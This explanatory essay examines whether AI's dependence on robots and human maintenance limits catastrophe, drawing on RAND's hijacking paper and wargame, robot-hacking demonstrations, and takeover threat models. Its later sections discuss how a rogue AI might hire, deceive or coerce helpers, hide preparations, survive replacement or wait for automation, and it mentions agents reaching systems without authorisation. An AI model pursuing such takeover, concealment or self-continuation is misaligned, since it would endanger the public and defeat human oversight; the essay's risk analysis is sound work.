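Both named signs that would change their minds. Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robot software made no progress over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also expects machines of some kind to take over more of the work of making chips and power, and would lengthen her forecast if they didn't.

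Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He treats humanoids as the best early warning because specialised machines usually leave a person to do the tasks they can't. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were still essential. If the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre, that would be a sign that he was wrong.

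Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, which counts somewhat against him by that last test. But he was thinking of cheap, reliable robots that could take over people's work, and a robot that greets visitors at a theme park is weak evidence of that. Counterpoint expects more visible growth in logistics, electronics and car manufacturing in the first half of 2027. Sales to those industries, especially repeat orders from companies that have already worn out their first robots, would be much better evidence than total shipments.

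## Which attacks do these limits leave possible?

Lee may well be right that machines will need people for decades, but those machines could still be dangerous in the meantime. An attacker can take over machines that somebody else looks after, or get people to do the charging, the repairs and the thinking, so it doesn't have to build machines that look after themselves.

### Robots that belong to someone else

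*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, the RAND paper that ranks attackers by the harm they could do, is mainly about hijacking. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from working for an enemy. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for an employee who turns against their organisation. Like that employee, the robot is already inside the building, where people expect to see it. An attacker who finds a flaw shared by many robots might hijack them all at once.

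An attacker who hijacks robots for a single strike avoids most of these limits. If someone took over 1,000 G1 humanoids with batteries half full on average, the robots would have about an hour of power left. Even if each one broke down every 140 working hours, as in Lee's example, only about seven would fail during that hour.

A hijacker would find it much harder to keep a campaign going. Once the robots started attacking people, their owners would stop charging them. The attacker could hijack others, but only until the owners fixed the flaw or unplugged their machines. Secret misuse could last far longer, because the owner would keep charging and repairing the robot. A hijacked robot could send pictures of a factory to a foreign government for years while doing its normal work.

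Vermeer and colleagues list these possible harms:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile state** | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| **Organised group** | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
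| **Individual** | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

Individual assaults and mass-casualty events are single strikes, but an attacker would need human crews or a steady supply of fresh robots for longer campaigns and wars.

The paper's worst-case example is a hypothetical coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would endanger a million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Rebuilding might be slow, because robots might by then do much of the repair work, leaving too few trained people. Machines look harmless today because they depend on people for maintenance, but in that future the dependence would be reversed.

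These warnings are about future robots. The worst cases assume AGI and robots that move easily, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run the AGI. Today's robots don't combine these abilities. Vermeer and colleagues cite OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AGI could arrive before 2030, but also surveys in which AI researchers suggest it may take longer.

An update can replace a robot's software overnight, but it can't add arms to a robot vacuum cleaner, and robot vacuum cleaners still vastly outnumber humanoids. Driverless cars and large drones are a more immediate worry because they don't need hands to hurt people.

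The paper recommends making robots safe by design, securing them against tampering and hacking, and backing both with law. Several of its proposals would build in the kind of limits that sceptics count on. So that a hijacker couldn't do much with a household robot, makers could cap its speed and grip strength, fit no more computing power than its job requires, and let it accept new software only through a cable at an authorised charging station.

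These limits would also restrict a robot's owner in some cases. Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving robots little computing power of their own and banning most wireless reception. But a robot with little computing power needs a radio link to a data centre for difficult work, so one that obeyed both rules could do only simple jobs. The researchers accept that nearly every restriction on capable robots has an economic cost, and that malicious builders might ignore the rules.

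### How hard is a robot to hijack?

Security researchers have already taken control of several commercial robots. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) collects their demonstrations. In 2025 researchers found an undocumented way to reach one of Unitree's four-legged robots over the internet. Others found a flaw in several Unitree models, including the G1, that let anyone within radio range take full control. A compromised robot could then infect others nearby. In another demonstration, researchers took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it move.

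Researchers have steered self-driving and drone systems without altering their software, by placing misleading text where the cameras could see it. A person would probably ignore a sign that made no sense, so these attacks work partly because the systems understand the world poorly. The same poor understanding that may stop a robot from carrying out an attack can also make it easier to turn against its owner.

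Recorded Future sells information about security threats, so it has an interest in making those threats seem serious, but other people did the research it describes. It also mentions a real incident in which a hacker made Ecovacs robot vacuums shout obscenities and racial slurs. It considers a major physical incident involving hijacked or malfunctioning robots almost certain within ten years.

The demonstrations still fall well short of RAND's scenario. A flaw that spreads over short-range radio could affect 100 robots in one warehouse, but not 100 robots in separate homes. To hijack robots everywhere at once, an attacker would need access over the internet or through the maker's update system. The maker already has that access, which is one reason RAND worries about American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Unitree, a Chinese company, has alone made perhaps a fifth or more of the world's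 humanoids.

Even then, each hijacked robot would be as clumsy as it was before, so one that couldn't open an unfamiliar drawer still couldn't.

### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND has also explored how the American government might respond if a large number of machines began attacking people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. Of the 50 places across the four groups, current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

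In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyber attack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the government had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

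The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, so they made identifying the attacker quickly a high priority. They also wanted backups for essential services, secure communications and a plan written before any crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had already spread as far as the scenario described.

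Every group wanted to shut down the infected machines, but the players didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government could organise a shutdown. The government would need help from the many companies, some of them abroad, that make and run such machines. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since hijacked software might ignore a command. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

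The exercises don't show that an AI could do any of this, because the scenario assumed that it had. But they do reveal a gap in the argument that there is little need to worry. A machine that depends on human electricity and maintenance is easy to stop only if people know which machine to cut off and can manage without it. Cutting power to a city to stop an AI, for example, would also cut power to the city's water pumps.

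### Hired, deceived and coerced helpers

People can supply almost everything the machines lack. A person can open a crate, replace a worn motor and notice a smell of burning without any special training data. Recorded Future says that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only uncrewed machines, the first recorded assault of its kind in the war. The machines didn't have to be self-sufficient because they had an army's support.

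The imaginary fleet of 1,000 robots holding a port would need about 70 mechanics' shifts a day and at least 36 remote helpers on duty around the clock. With 40-hour weeks, that comes to about 250 employees. At $40,000 a year each, their wages for three months would be about $2.5 million, much less than the robots would cost. It would be harder to find 250 people willing to keep repairing and assisting robots that were holding a port by force. A state could order soldiers to do it, but a rogue AI would have to pay, deceive or coerce people.

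*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND's extinction study, suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people. This would require the AI to steal the money, keep it and stay anonymous, but it wouldn't require any progress in robotics.

Cotra's point in her debate with Lee, that an AI is more dangerous if it needs fewer people, applies here too. A small group can keep a secret more easily. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of giving a plan away, independently of the others, the chance that n helpers all keep it secret is

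$$0.99^n$$

If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing the secret, ten helpers keep it about 90 percent of the time, 100 helpers 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 almost never. People who don't know what they are working on are much less likely to expose it. If each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, 1,000 helpers keep the secret about 90 percent of the time, but a million almost certainly don't.

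Coercion also gets harder as the number of captives grows, because controlling a million people would take a police force, whose members would need watching too. And an AI couldn't hold all the captives in one place, because they would have to repair machines in places as far apart as Taiwan and Chile.

An AI would not need to coerce most of the people it depends on. Tens of millions of people already run power stations, mines and chip factories for a living, and an AI can keep using what they produce as long as the economy works. Its dependence on people therefore discourages attacks that would wreck the economy, but does little to discourage smaller ones. An AI that killed 10,000 people in one city would probably still have electricity the next day, unless people deliberately cut it off.

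### Attacks that need few robots

Some of the most worrying attacks hardly involve robots. In a cyber attack on a power or water company, the company powers and maintains the machines that the attacker misuses. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems without authorisation, according to the companies that made them. Once a disease is spreading from person to person, it needs no batteries, spare parts or machines that understand their surroundings. Making one would still require laboratory work, so an AI without capable robots would need people to help it, knowingly or not. Safeguards around people and laboratories are therefore more relevant than the state of robotics. Axios mentions another RAND report, which sets out nine ways to stop people from using AI to create biological weapons.

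### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of AI development, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out in an essay that if everyone suddenly died in a world like today's, the AI would probably lose too.

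The essay estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. Like Lee, it points out that much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' minds. An AI that killed the people who make the chips and run the power stations would lose its supply of new chips and electricity.

A sufficiently clever AI might work out how to do all of people's jobs, but it couldn't be confident without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Practising beforehand would also be risky, because even if people can't tell whether an AI is lying about its goals, they would much more easily notice it making chips and running its own power grid.

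### Waiting until the machines are ready

An AI's simplest way around this problem is to wait. People might pay for the preparations themselves, although the essay assumes they would notice and object. If Cotra is right that companies will automate chip making and power generation for profit, their owners will order the tests that AI Impacts expects an AI to hide, and will probably advertise a fully automated chip factory.

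A reader of AI Impacts complains that the essay overlooks obvious partial solutions because it doesn't consider the problem from the AI's point of view. The reader suggests imagining a person with the influence that AI might soon have, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people. They might buy spare parts or pay for solar panels and batteries at a data centre. These steps wouldn't replace the world's chip industry, but they could keep the AI running for longer.

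Waiting works only if the AI cares enough about the distant future to be patient, and if nobody stops or replaces it first. AI companies release new models every few months. An AI that had to wait ten years would need to survive many rounds of replacement, or trust that its successors would want the same things. Competition from other AIs might also make it hurry.

How long it would have to wait depends on how fast robots can multiply. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI converting all the world's car factories to make robots and creating a robot economy within months. The AI would steer today's robots from a data centre as they welded and screwed parts together. Unskilled workers, coached by AI, might do the work in the meantime. This is much faster than even Epoch's ambitious forecast, but Epoch assumed that people would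 run the factories, while Kokotajlo assumes that superintelligent AI would.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a takeover scenario that needs no superintelligence. An AI would take power in one country with human help, rule through a figurehead, and secretly have robots build more robots there. The essay's guess is that this could take about a year, although the robot industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Both the speed and the secrecy seem very unlikely. Other governments can count mines, power stations and cargo ships from space, and even by the essay's account, hiding the project could be difficult.

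### Starting again from scrap

An AI might also survive a sudden end of humanity without running the whole grid. It could keep a few chips and robots going on solar power and use parts that people had left behind to build more.

Energy would not be the main problem. A chip that draws one kilowatt uses nearly five times as much electricity as a G1 working day and night, so it would need 14 to 19 rooftop solar panels. A large AI model might run on eight such chips, which would need batteries for the night and 115 to 155 panels, far fewer than a single solar farm has.

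The robots would be the weak point. Suppose the AI starts with 1,000 and can double their number every three months by scavenging parts. After two and a half years it would have about a million, before many of its chips had worn out. But if each robot breaks down weekly and the others can fix only 95 percent of the faults, the AI would lose almost half its robots every three months, so the size of the fleet would hardly change. If it started with only two robots, a couple of accidents could end the project.

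Rebuilding from scrap would therefore work only if the robots were already good at unfamiliar repairs. They would need to salvage parts from machines they had never seen, and later learn to make chips before the supply of old ones ran out. Even if this worked, a careful AI would have little reason to prefer it to waiting.

### Keeping people

An AI could avoid the problem by taking control without killing everyone. Cotra says in her January post that AI systems might gain self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret. AI Impacts raises the same possibility but thinks it would be hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of skilled people all over the world, not just a small group it had chosen.

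The Existential Risk Observatory's main criticism of RAND is that it calculated how hard it would be for an AI to kill all of humanity directly, when the AI would only have to defeat humanity. The Observatory argues that anyone seizing power needs control first and seldom gets it by killing everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. On this view, an AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

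The comparison leaves out the German invasion, which was in its fifth day when the bombing came. The Dutch surrendered to an army that then occupied the country and could enforce its orders street by street. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots to do the same, so the limits on machines would still matter unless enough people took its side.

A reader objected that the critics had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction. The reply was that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and that an AI in permanent control would have no need to hurry. This assumes the AI could stay in control for years while relying on people to run its power stations, and those people could strike or sabotage the equipment. But human rulers have also depended on their subjects for food and labour, and many kept power for a long time.

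RAND and its critics agree more than their dispute suggests. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI would need, among other things, the ability to persuade people to help. The Existential Risk Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. The two sides disagree mostly about whether to count a takeover as the beginning of an extinction.

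An AI's dependence on people would protect many of them only while it lasted. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. The paper describes itself as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so its reasons are more useful than its numbers. An AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a transitional period. But a weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one, because it would find it harder to win without mass killing. The limits on machines could therefore make a takeover less likely but increase the number of deaths if one happened.

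Once the AI no longer needed people, their survival would depend on what it wanted. The notes estimate that keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month and use under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even slight concern for them might be enough. A commenter replies that a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and that someone who likes peaches far more than apples buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. The author answers that people do make small sacrifices for things they care about slightly, and that few would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. This answer depends on an AI's preferences resembling human ones in that respect.

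### An AI that doesn't mind dying

AI Impacts accepts that its argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, but thinks such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone. The usual fear is that an AI with long-term goals would seize resources and remove anyone who might get in its way, and an AI without such goals would have much less to gain from doing so. AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder-suicide, so the possibility deserves attention even if it seems less likely.

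*One does not simply replace the humans*, a short forum post, points out, as RAND did, that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep running long enough to find the survivors. But if it only wanted to do as much damage as possible in one attack, losing power the next day wouldn't matter.
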